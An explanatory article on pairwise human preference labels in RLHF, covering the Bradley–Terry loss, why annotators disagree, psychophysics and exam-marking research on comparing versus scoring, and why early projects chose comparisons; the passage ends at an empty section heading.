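# Pairwise human preference labels in RLHF, and why annotators disagree about the same pair

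## What a pairwise preference label is and what training does with it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores whatever the system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Nobody has managed to write such a rule for a task like answering questions helpfully, so RLHF fits one to data. People judge outputs, developers use those judgements to train a second model (the reward model) to score outputs, and they then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. The feedback can take many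 forms, including corrections and written comments, but for language models it is usually a choice between two outputs for the same prompt. A pairwise preference label records which of the two the annotator, the person judging them, picked as better.

One such pair comes from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators on each, which *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searched for disagreements. The prompt is "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" Answer A is 356 words long and lists factors to consider, starting with style. Answer B is 53 words long, and its gist is that the choice depends on personal preference. Annotator 1 chose A, and annotator 2 chose B.

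The training data now contains two records with the same prompt and the same two answers. Annotator 1's record labels A "chosen" and B "rejected", and annotator 2's record reverses the labels. Neither record contains a reason. MultiPref's annotators also marked whether their preferred answer was slightly or significantly better, but according to Lambert's 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone reduces such judgements to chosen and rejected before fitting a reward model.

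### From the label to the language model

The best-documented early version of the pipeline is the one OpenAI built for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict the next word of a text. They first fine-tuned it on answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts, so that it would answer a question instead of continuing it. The RLHF stage starts from this fine-tuned model.

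The first step is to sample outputs. A language model generates text by drawing each word (strictly, each token) from a probability distribution, so running it several times on one prompt yields different answers. The two necklace answers could have come from one model or from two.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge outputs for some 33,000 prompts. To save time, it showed them between four and nine answers at once and asked for a ranking, which software then split into pairs. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one ranking together fixed the problem.

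The next step is to train a reward model, which is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The model takes a prompt and one answer, and the number is its score for that answer. Training adjusts the model until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. OpenAI's reward models correctly predicted only 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% of the choices made by annotators left out of the training.

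The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores each answer, and proximal policy optimisation adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm subtracts a penalty from the score, equal to β times a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to what the annotators judged, and a language model that drifts far enough will produce high-scoring outputs that no person would choose.

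No annotator takes part in this last step. Annotators 1 and 2's opinions about necklaces affect the finished model only through the scores that the reward model gives to A and B.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that uses the same labels without a separate reward model. DPO computes an answer's score from the language model, as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability at the start of training. It adjusts the model so that chosen answers outscore rejected ones.

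Human preferences greatly improved these early models. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In 2026, preference training is one of several stages. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* places it after instruction tuning and before reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Preferences cover what programs can't check, mainly style.

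Preference data still consists of pairs with one output marked above the other, but the labels no longer come only from people. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) trains reward models on 155,577 human choices from Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models, and also on labels that Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced for the same pairs. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an existing open reward model. It takes its prompts from a well-known human preference dataset but leaves that dataset's human choices out of the reinforcement learning. In *Thomson* (2026), the pairs are alternative next moves at a turning point in a long research task, and they are used in a DPO stage that prepares the model for reinforcement learning.

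### The Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model outputs scores, while the labels are choices, so something has to connect the two. Nearly always it is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things from the results of paired contests, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared to the Elo ratings of chess players. If answer A has score rA and answer B has score rB, the probability that an annotator picks A is

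P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it, so there is always some chance that the annotator chooses the lower-scoring answer.

To fit the scores, training needs a measure of how badly they predict a given label. The usual one is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the answer the annotator actually chose:

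loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

Suppose the reward model currently gives the long necklace answer 1.2 and the short one 0.4. The gap is 0.8 and P(A over B) is 0.69. Annotator 1 chose A, so the loss on that label is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Annotator 2 chose B, to which the formula gave a probability of only 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. The asymmetry grows with the gap:

| Gap (rA − rB) | P(A over B) | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B |
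|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Each label also pushes the gap wider or narrower, with a strength equal to the probability the formula gave to the opposite choice. At a gap of 0.8, annotator 1's label widens the gap with a strength of 0.31, and annotator 2's less expected label narrows it with a strength of 0.69, more than twice as much. With one label each way, the pushes balance only when rA equals rB, so the formula treats a split between annotators as evidence that the two answers are about equally good.

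The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4, or any other pair 0.8 apart, would give the same 0.69 and the same losses, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, changes neither the predicted choices nor the best language model under the penalised objective. OpenAI had to set a zero point by hand, and shifted the scores so that its human-written answers averaged 0. Annotator 1's label records that A beat B, and it would be the same if both answers were poor.

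Under the penalised objective, the size of the reward gap between two answers matters as well as their order. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model need only put answers in the right order, which is true for picking the best of a batch. But the exact solution to the penalised objective, which Rafailov and colleagues write out, gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). If the starting model is equally likely to produce the two necklace answers, a gap of 0.8 makes A about 2.2 times as probable as B when β is 1, and about 3,000 times as probable when β is 0.1. Real training stops short of the exact solution, but it can still turn a preference that the Bradley-Terry formula puts at 69 to 31 into a model that almost never gives the short answer.

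A choice between two answers gives the reward model at most one bit of information, and an average of 0.89 bits if one answer already has a 69% chance of being preferred. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) puts the maximum for a score from 1 to 10 at about 3.3 bits, though whether people can score reliably enough to reach it is a separate question. A ranking of nine answers can be split into 36 pairs, but there are only 362,880 ways to order nine answers, so the whole ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. The 36 labels therefore cannot be independent, which is consistent with the overfitting that OpenAI ran into.

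The main thing the single bit omits is the annotator's reason. Annotator 1 may have liked the detail in the long answer or the tidy list, or may have taken length as a sign of effort. A reward model has to infer from thousands of other pairs which of these features raised the score, then combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into one number.

### One score for everyone

The formula contains a score for A and a score for B but no term for the person choosing. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) formally states the assumption that a single function of the prompt and the answer gives each answer its score, and that the differences between scores determine the probability of every choice. Under this assumption, everyone shares the same underlying score for each answer, and when two people choose differently, the difference is random error. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered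 Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) notes that the model "assumes all annotators are identical".

In the necklace example, this means that annotators 1 and 2 both value the long answer at 1.2 and the short one at 0.4. Annotator 2 chose B because judgement is noisy, which leads to that choice 31% of the time. If asked again with no memory of the first answer, annotator 2 would probably choose A.

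The other possibility is that annotator 2 likes short answers and would choose B every time. Imagine a hundred annotators who each judge the pair once, with 69 choosing A and 31 choosing B. We would expect this split if every annotator had a 69% chance of choosing A, but also if 69 of them firmly preferred the long answer and 31 firmly preferred the short one. Training on the pooled labels gives the same reward gap of 0.8 in both cases. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity a "hidden context", meaning something that affects the label but is not given to the reward model. More pairwise labels may not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot recover the mixture of preferences in a varied group of annotators, and that doing so requires rankings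 of three or more answers.

If a third necklace answer, C, scored −0.4, B would beat C with probability 0.69 and A would beat C with probability 0.83. Because each answer has a single score, the formula cannot represent a group that mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. People do produce such cycles when a different quality decides each comparison.

One variant in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate* drops the assumption that all annotators are equally noisy. It multiplies the gap between the two responses' scores by a reliability number for each annotator, so a careless annotator's predicted choices are closer to a coin toss. All annotators still share the same underlying scores, so the model can represent them only as more or less reliable judges of the same quality.

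*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical treatment of human labelling in general, distinguishes two sources of disagreement. People may differ in which label they believe is correct, and they may be inconsistent in expressing what they believe. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, treats both as inconsistency. Telling them apart in the necklace case would require at least a second answer from annotator 2 to the same question, but most preference datasets contain only one answer per person per pair.

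## How reliably people compare things and how reliably they score them

Training on choices instead of scores makes sense if people compare two things more reliably than they score one. The belief that they do is much older than RLHF. It draws on laboratory experiments in which people judged tones, weights and lines, and on exam boards' attempts to find a better way to mark essays.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

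Most preference datasets ask an annotator about each pair only once. But a person who compares the same two objects again does not always pick the same one, whether the objects are weights or handwriting samples. The psychologist Louis Thurstone built a theory on this inconsistency in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He reasoned that a person's perception of an object must fluctuate. Each time a judge looks at a handwriting sample, they perceive it somewhere on a scale of excellence, usually near a typical value and sometimes well above or below it. Thurstone called the standard deviation of these perceived values the discriminal dispersion, which is large for an ambiguous sample. A judge who compares A with B picks whichever looks better at that moment.

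The law turns the share of choices into a distance on the scale:

S(A) − S(B) = x · √(σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB)

S(A) and S(B) are the typical values of the two objects, σA and σB are their dispersions, and r is the correlation between their fluctuations. The square root is the standard deviation of the perceived difference, and x comes from the judgements. If a judge picks A 75% of the time, the perceived difference is above zero 75% of the time. On a normal curve, this means the average difference is 0.67 standard deviations above zero, so x is 0.67.

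Converting that distance to other units requires the dispersions, which nobody can observe directly, so Thurstone set out five cases that differ in how much they assume. Case V, the simplest, gives every object the same dispersion and sets r to zero. The square root is then 1.41 dispersions, which puts A 0.95 dispersions above B. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling". Case V closely resembles the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

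| Share choosing A | Thurstone: standard deviations of the difference | Bradley–Terry: score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.60 |

The two columns are nearly proportional up to about 90%, so the choice of curve hardly matters in that range. They diverge for more lopsided pairs, whose distances are also the hardest to estimate from a small sample. With 100 judgements of each pair, Thurstone's formula gives the estimated distance a standard error of about 0.13 when 55% choose A and 0.37 when 99% do.

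The correlation r reflects how judging one object affects the judgement of the other. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both handwriting samples, which makes r positive. Contrast makes r negative, because a fine sample can make its neighbour look worse. The same 75% implies a distance of 0.67 dispersions if r is 0.5, and 1.17 if r is −0.5. Thurstone guessed that contrast would be strong for weights and shades of grey but slight for complicated things like handwriting.

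The best argument for comparisons is that they remove the effect of an examiner's leniency or severity. When one examiner is lenient and another severe, their marks reflect the examiner as well as the essay. When a lenient examiner compares two essays, the leniency raises both equally, so it doesn't change the result.

In its basic form, Thurstone's law of comparative judgement describes one judge who compares the same pair many times. Thurstone extended it to groups in which each person judges once, as is usual in RLHF, provided the group does not split into camps that favour or dislike particular features. A group in which some people like long answers and others like short ones fails that condition. The comparisons also can't be used to determine which side is right. In a companion article, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone stressed that the proportions in the law are proportions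 of similar judgements, not correct ones, because a quality like excellence has no objective standard.

None of this shows that people compare better than they score. Thurstone's article describes a method for building a scale out of comparisons and doesn't test comparison against scoring. In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) found that advocates of comparison in schools rarely cite anyone except Thurstone and the Cambridge psychologist Donald Laming to support the claim that people are better at comparing. Laming's work is part of a separate line of experiments on how badly people judge one thing on its own.

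### Telling tones apart and naming them

In an absolute identification experiment, a participant learns a numbered set of stimuli that differ in only one respect, such as ten tones of different pitch numbered 1 to 10. The experimenter then plays one tone at a time, and the participant gives its number and is usually told the correct answer afterwards. People do this surprisingly badly, as George Miller drew attention to in 1956. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews later research on the problem.

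Researchers measure performance in bits. Someone who could name eight tones without error would transmit 3 bits, and someone who could name sixteen would transmit 4. In practice, the number of bits stops rising while the set is still small. The review gives limits of about 2.3 bits for pitch, 2.2 for loudness, 1.7 for the saltiness of a solution and 1.5 for the strength of a smell. A limit of 2.3 bits means naming about five tones perfectly, and 1.5 bits means naming about three smells. People do better at judging position along a line, at 3.2 bits or a little more. Yet when people hear two tones in a row and only have to say which is louder, they can distinguish many more levels, potentially hundreds according to *A sequential model of two-choice intensity identification* (2025).

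When Brown, Neath and Chater spaced a set of tones further apart, widening the range from 420–563 Hz to 363–652 Hz, participants' mistakes hardly changed. Lacouture and Marley found that people could tell stimulus 5 from stimulus 6 almost perfectly when those were the only two in the experiment, but did much worse on the same two when they belonged to a larger set. So the limit has something to do with having many possible answers, not with the ear.

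Answers also depend on earlier stimuli. People judge a stimulus as closer to the previous one than it is, so a middling tone gets too high a number after a loud tone. Stimuli from further back have a slight opposite effect. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment without strong sequence effects.

They explained all of this by proposing that people never identify a stimulus on its own. In their relative judgment model, a listener has no lasting memory of how loud each numbered tone is. If the listener has just been told that the last tone was number 4, and the next one sounds three steps higher, the listener adds 3 to 4 and answers 7. Traces of earlier differences contaminate the current one, which produces the sequence effects. The listener also has a limited capacity for translating a difference into a number, and that capacity must cover all the answers still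 possible. Spacing the tones further apart in loudness does not help because it does not reduce the number of possible answers.

Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, objected that the model fits the averages but gets detailed predictions wrong. After tone 1, a listener who hears the pitch rise has nine possible answers, 2 to 10. After tone 5, a rise leaves only five. According to the model, the extra possibilities should make people less accurate after a big jump. In Lacouture's experiment with line lengths ten years earlier, people were most accurate after the biggest jumps. Brown and colleagues found settings that corrected this prediction, but those settings made other predictions worse.

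Stewart replied the same year in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, conceding that accuracy rises after large jumps. The rise appeared in all four data sets Stewart examined, which came from four laboratories, two using tones and two using lengths. The model did produce the rise when Stewart fitted it to every response instead of to summary plots, but the rise was too small. The fit improved when the model allowed people to use the stimulus before last as their reference point. Stewart acknowledged that if any earlier stimulus can serve as a reference, the model becomes one with long-term memory, so relative and absolute judgement may be two ends of a continuum.

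*Relative judgement is relatively difficult* (Guest, Adelman and Kent, 2016) tested the model more directly by asking people to make the comparisons it assumes. Participants saw one line after another and reported the size of the jump. They did this poorly, and their accuracy varied with jump size in quite a different way from accuracy in identification. If people cannot report the difference between two successive lines, it is hard to see how they could rely on it to name the second. In another experiment, participants identified eight line lengths, and also picked out which of eight lines in a circle matched one in the centre, a task that imitates looking up a stimulus in a set of remembered examples. Performance on the two tasks was similar, with the same kinds of confusion and the same advantage for the shortest and longest lines. However, *Autocorrelation in category judgement* (Laming,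 2023) found that in absolute identification without feedback, successive answers were strongly correlated when the stimulus repeated and hardly at all after a large change. Other researchers had seen the same pattern in estimates of loudness. Laming takes this as support for the view that people judge each stimulus against the one before it.

Researchers disagree about whether people score a stimulus by comparing it with the last one they saw or with remembered examples. Both sides agree that people score by comparison, and this matters more to someone collecting ratings, because the dataset does not record what each annotator compared an answer with. An annotator who rates a mediocre answer straight after an excellent one may judge it by a different standard from an annotator who has just read ten poor ones. A pairwise question at least gives both annotators the same answer to compare against.

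The experiments are weaker support for pairwise labels than they may seem. A name that transmits 2.3 bits carries more information than a choice between two options, which carries at most one bit. The stimuli also vary in only one way, while two answers to a question differ in accuracy, length, tone and much else. People can identify more stimuli when the stimuli differ in more ways. In the 1950s Pollack and Ficks varied tones in six ways at once, including pitch, loudness and direction, and their listeners transmitted 7.2 bits, enough to identify about 150 different tones. That is only about 1.2 bits for each of the six qualities, so people seem able to judge many things at once, but each of them crudely. Nobody has shown that a person rating a 300-word answer has the same limit as a person naming tones.

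### Comparing essays in pairs

Exam marking comes closer to what annotators do. In the method that education researchers call comparative judgement, examiners compare two students' essays at a time and pick the better one, without a mark scheme. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the choices then gives each essay a score.

Comparative judgement appears to produce very reliable scores. Kelly and colleagues cite an overview of 16 such exercises, conducted between 1998 and 2015, with reliabilities from 0.73 to 0.99. These figures are scale separation reliability, the estimated share of the variation between essay scores that reflects real differences rather than error. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays judged by 23 teachers and examiners. But the scores correlated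 at only 0.63 with the essays' ordinary marks.

Adaptive pairing partly explains the high reliability reported for comparative judgement of essays. The software uses the results so far to pair essays of similar quality, because comparing a very good essay with a very bad one provides little information. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) simulated exercises with random judgements and found that adaptive pairing could still produce reliabilities above 0.8. This probably happens because essays with lucky early wins are paired with each other. The winner then appears to have beaten a strong opponent and moves further up, which spreads out the scale as if the differences were real. If annotators are shown the closest pairs when preference data is collected, reliability figures calculated from that data may be inflated in the same way.

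Random pairing avoids this problem, and two English studies used it to test comparison directly against marking. In *Rank ordering versus marking*, a 2017 study for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, Holmes, Black and Morin took 60 students' answers to each of three history questions from exams that students sit at about 17. For each question, 12 to 15 examiners each compared 60 random pairs of answers and also ranked all 60 answers using a few agreed sample answers. Six to eight examiners had already marked the answers with the official mark scheme.

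Two examiners who marked the same answers agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.54. For the comparisons, scale separation reliability was 0.87 or 0.88. The first figure describes a pair of individual examiners, while the second describes a scale that pools 23 to 27 judgements of each answer, so the gap does not show a large advantage for comparison. The Spearman–Brown formula, which is standard in testing, predicts how reliability grows with pooling. If single markers correlate at 0.53, the average of seven markers should have a reliability of about 0.89. The formula also puts the reliability of one comparison per answer at only about 0.2. These conversions are rough because the measures do not match exactly, but they suggest that the high figures come from the number of judgements.

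Holmes and colleagues avoided the mismatch by measuring how well each method predicted the students' marks on the other history paper. Averaged over the three questions, all three methods came out between 0.56 and 0.58. Comparison was faster by their estimate. Each judgement took about five minutes and covered two answers. By randomly discarding comparisons, they estimated that about five per answer, or 12½ minutes of an examiner's time, would predict as well as double marking, which they put at up to 30 minutes. However, they had not timed the marking and took the 30-minute figure from the ranking task. With so few comparisons, the statistical model was also close to failing.

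In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), Benton and Gallacher of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment asked where the benefit of comparative judgement comes from. They used 150 English essays of about 500 words by 16-year-olds. Seventeen examiners had each marked every essay, and separate groups of examiners had judged the same essays in random pairs and in adaptive pairs.

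Their main idea was to create comparisons from existing marks. For each real comparison, they took the marks that one of the 17 markers had given the two essays and declared the essay with the higher mark the winner, breaking ties at random. They fitted the same statistical model to these artificial choices, then checked how well each set of scores agreed with the students' other results in English.

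| Method | Judgements per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with English Language coursework | Correlation with English Literature result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average of two marks | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Two marks, adjusted for severity | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons, random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Real comparisons, adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 25.2 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
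| Artificial comparisons made from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The artificial comparisons did as well as the real ones, even though experienced markers of that paper made the real ones and the 17 markers had never marked the question before. This suggests that putting two essays side by side did not sharpen the examiners' judgement. Benton and Gallacher concluded that comparative judgement works because each essay gets many judgements and a statistical model combines them. The model also removes differences in severity, which an ordinary statistical adjustment can do for marks. That adjustment alone closed almost half the gap between one mark and the random comparisons. The adaptive pairs had a reported reliability of 0.97, against 0.72 for the random ones, but predicted the students' other results less well.

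Comparison was again faster per judgement, at 3.5 minutes for two essays against an estimated 7 for marking one. But the exercise used more than 13 judgements per essay, so it took as long as triple marking and predicted only as well as double marking. Holmes and colleagues found that comparison made better use of time because they simulated much smaller exercises and their marking estimate was longer. Neither study settles which method is more efficient. The samples are also small, with fewer than 130 students behind each correlation, so gaps of a few hundredths in the table could be chance. The Cambridge study does rule out a large benefit from seeing two essays together, at least for experienced examiners marking English.

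The link between essay length and score was much the same whether examiners compared essays or marked them, though very short essays did get low scores. This is mildly reassuring about comparison as a format, since one worry had been that judges in a hurry would pick the longer essay. The result doesn't show how paid annotators without an examiner's training would choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

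Comparative judgement gets its reliability from pooling many judgements. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 data sets from several disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally sufficient. They also recommended aiming for a scale separation reliability of 0.8, above the usual 0.7. In a preference dataset, an answer is often compared with just one other answer, once, and the reward model pools judgements across thousands of different pairs instead. It can still learn a preference that recurs across many prompts, but the label on a particular pair is about as unreliable as any single judgement.

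*Comparative judgement in education research* also notes that comparisons are more reliable when the items vary more in quality. Exam essays run from very good to nearly blank, but two answers sampled from the same language model may be almost equally good. A method that is reliable on a whole year group's essays can therefore be much less reliable on those answers.

Reliability also depends on who judges. *The validity of comparative judgement* (Jones and Inglis, 2023), a reply to Kelly and colleagues, collects evidence that scores from comparative judgement agree with other measures of the same skills. But in some of Jones and Inglis's studies, mathematicians and people who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16 compared the same work, and the non-experts' judgements were unreliable. Two groups can each judge reliably and still apply different standards. Kelly and colleagues describe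 an exercise in which students and teachers separately compared written explanations of a chemistry experiment. The students' scale had a reliability of 0.89 and the teachers' 0.87, but the students had rewarded factual recall and the teachers scientific explanation.

Evidence from shorter texts and from psychological testing conflicts on whether comparisons are more reliable than ratings. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* found that people choosing between written arguments tended to pick those that supported more accurate answers, or that came from experts or larger teams. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* cites work by Kiritchenko and Mohammad in which picking the best and worst of a small set of words or phrases gave more reliable results than rating each one, both across the group and when one person repeated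 the task. *CurmElo*, which describes a system for ranking by forced choice, summarises direct comparisons from psychological testing in which forced choice was less biased than rating scales but also less reliable. It also cites evidence that people do not always consider both options before choosing.

Comparing long texts strains memory in a way that comparing tones or short phrases does not. A judge can't take in two 500-word essays at once and has to remember the first while reading the second. Kelly and colleagues quote Tom Bramley, of the simulation study, who suspected that judges in this position might fall back on an internal standard, which comparison was supposed to make unnecessary. They also restore the second half of a line that advocates of comparison often quote from Laming, who wrote that all judgements are comparisons of one thing with another and then added that "these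 judgments are little better than ordinal".

### When the question changes the answer

So far the question has been whether choices or scores measure a person's opinion with less noise. Other experiments suggest that the two may measure different opinions.

The psychologist Christopher Hsee studied the difference between joint evaluation, in which people see two options together, and separate evaluation, in which each person sees only one. In a 1996 experiment, students imagined shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and was as good as new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both were willing to pay an average of $19 for the first and $27 for the second. Students who saw only one were willing to pay more for the intact dictionary, at $24, than for the torn one, at $20. Hsee argued that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Hardly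 anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but a torn cover is obviously bad. Seeing both dictionaries lets people judge the number of entries by comparison.

Another of Hsee's experiments, from 1998, looks even more like a choice between a short answer and a long one with mistakes. One set of crockery had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 plus 16 more, nine of them broken. People who saw both sets would pay slightly more for the larger one, $32 against $30. They could see that it contained everything in the smaller set and seven more good pieces. People who saw only one set offered $33 for the smaller and only $23 for the larger, which on its own looked like a set with a lot of broken crockery.

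An annotator who sees two answers together is like the shoppers who saw both sets, while a chatbot user usually sees only one answer. Joint evaluation can help the annotator notice that one answer left out an important warning, which someone reading that answer alone would not realize was missing. It can also lead the annotator to give weight to a difference that no user would notice or care about, such as three extra items on a list. A reward model trained on pairs picks up both effects.

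Hsee's experiments changed the display and kept the question the same, whereas Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic changed the question. In experiments published in 1971, they offered students pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value. In a typical pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each is worth about $3.95 on average. The students first chose between the two bets in each pair, and later priced each bet separately. Of 173 students, 127 put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Random error would produce reversals in both directions, but 144 of the students never put the higher price on the safe bet after choosing the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern two years later among gamblers in a Las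 Vegas casino.

The usual explanation is that the form of the answer affects what people focus on. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually not far enough. In a choice they give more weight to the odds. On this account, people partly construct their preference while answering, rather than reporting a fixed one. Scores and choices may therefore rank AI outputs differently, even after averaging over many annotators. Switching from one to the other may change what the model learns to do, as well as how noisy the data are.

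People's choices may not fit on a single scale. Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that they can go in a circle. He used five bets, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. With each step, the chance of winning rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. Participants saw the odds as a shaded slice of a wheel, so they could barely see a one-step difference in the odds but could easily see the 25-cent difference in the prize. When choosing between neighbouring bets, several participants tended to take the bigger prize, preferring the first bet to the second, the second to the third, and so on. When offered the first and last bets together, they could see that the last had much better odds, and chose it.

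No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce such a circle. Annotators could plausibly behave like Tversky's participants, choosing the friendlier of two answers when it is only slightly less accurate, but rejecting the friendliest when they compare it with a much more accurate one. It is unclear how common this is. Tversky selected eight of 18 volunteers because they had shown signs of the pattern in a preliminary session, and when Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a stricter test, only one of the eight showed a significant violation of transitivity. Preference data would rarely reveal a circle, because the same annotator would have to judge all three pairs in a trio. The rankings that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT could not contain one, because annotators had to put the answers in order.

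## Choosing between comparisons, ratings and other kinds of feedback

Nearly all preference data for language models consists of comparisons, although research in psychology and exam marking has not shown comparison to be clearly better than scoring. Two early projects did much to establish the use of comparisons, mostly for practical reasons.

### How comparisons became the default

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players without writing a reward function. A contractor watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and marked one as better, marked them as equal, or said they were unable to compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. In eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 answers per task produced results close to those from training on the true reward function. The researchers also taught a hopping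 robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, by giving 900 answers themselves in under an hour.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, though they gave no figures for this. They did measure how well a reward model learned from each format when a program that knew the true reward stood in for the annotator, either naming the clip with the higher total reward or reporting the total itself. On the robotics tasks, the reward model learned much better from the choices, even though the totals contain more information. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the size of the rewards, which varies so much in these tasks that exact totals are hard to predict. On the Atari games, they had already reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which removed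 the difficulty, and neither format was consistently better. The program never made a mistake in either format, so the experiment shows that choices can be easier for a reward model to learn from, but not whether people find them easier to give.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues took the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), training GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles. In an early version of the task, their annotators, who were freelancers working through the data company Scale AI, scored each output from 1 to 10. The researchers accepted that a score could, at best, provide more information than a choice between outputs, but they abandoned scoring because of three problems.

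Two good annotators often use a rating scale differently. Suppose annotator 1 gives output A a 7 and output B an 8, while annotator 2 gives A a 4 and B a 5. Both think B is one point better. If both rate both outputs, the averages are 5.5 for A and 6.5 for B. But if annotator 1 happens to rate only A and annotator 2 only B, the dataset contains a 7 for A and a 5 for B. A reward model that learns from those two numbers will put A two points ahead, though both annotators prefer B. A single comparison from either annotator would have recorded B as better.

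The usual fix is to subtract each annotator's average score. If annotator 1 averages 7.5 over a large batch and annotator 2 averages 4.5, A becomes −0.5 and B becomes +0.5, which is the right order. This only works if each annotator has rated many outputs and their batches are similar in quality. It also doesn't correct for differences in how often annotators use the ends of the scale. When experts scored aesthetic quality from 1 to 5 for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. An expert at 81% is using the five-point scale almost as a yes-or-no question.

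The second problem was quality control. Scale AI mixed in test items on which several trusted annotators had already agreed, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. When most outputs deserve a 7 or an 8, a freelancer who always enters 7 without reading is rarely far off. After the switch from ratings, annotators picked the best of four outputs, so a freelancer who picked at random would match the expected answer only a quarter of the time.

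Finally, scores drifted as the language model changed during training, because annotators adjusted their standards to its current outputs. If the outputs improve and the standards rise with them, a late 7 describes a better output than an early 7, but the reward model learns to score them equally. Choosing among outputs from the same stage avoids this, though it can't by itself show that later outputs are better than earlier ones. To track progress, Ziegler and colleagues also collected sets that mixed two outputs from the original model with two from the current one. When added to the training data, these sets also put outputs from different stages on a common scale.

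All three problems arise when a project pools scores from many people over time and has to identify careless annotators. They would be good reasons to collect comparisons even if each person scored responses as accurately as they compared them.

### Tests of comparisons against ratings

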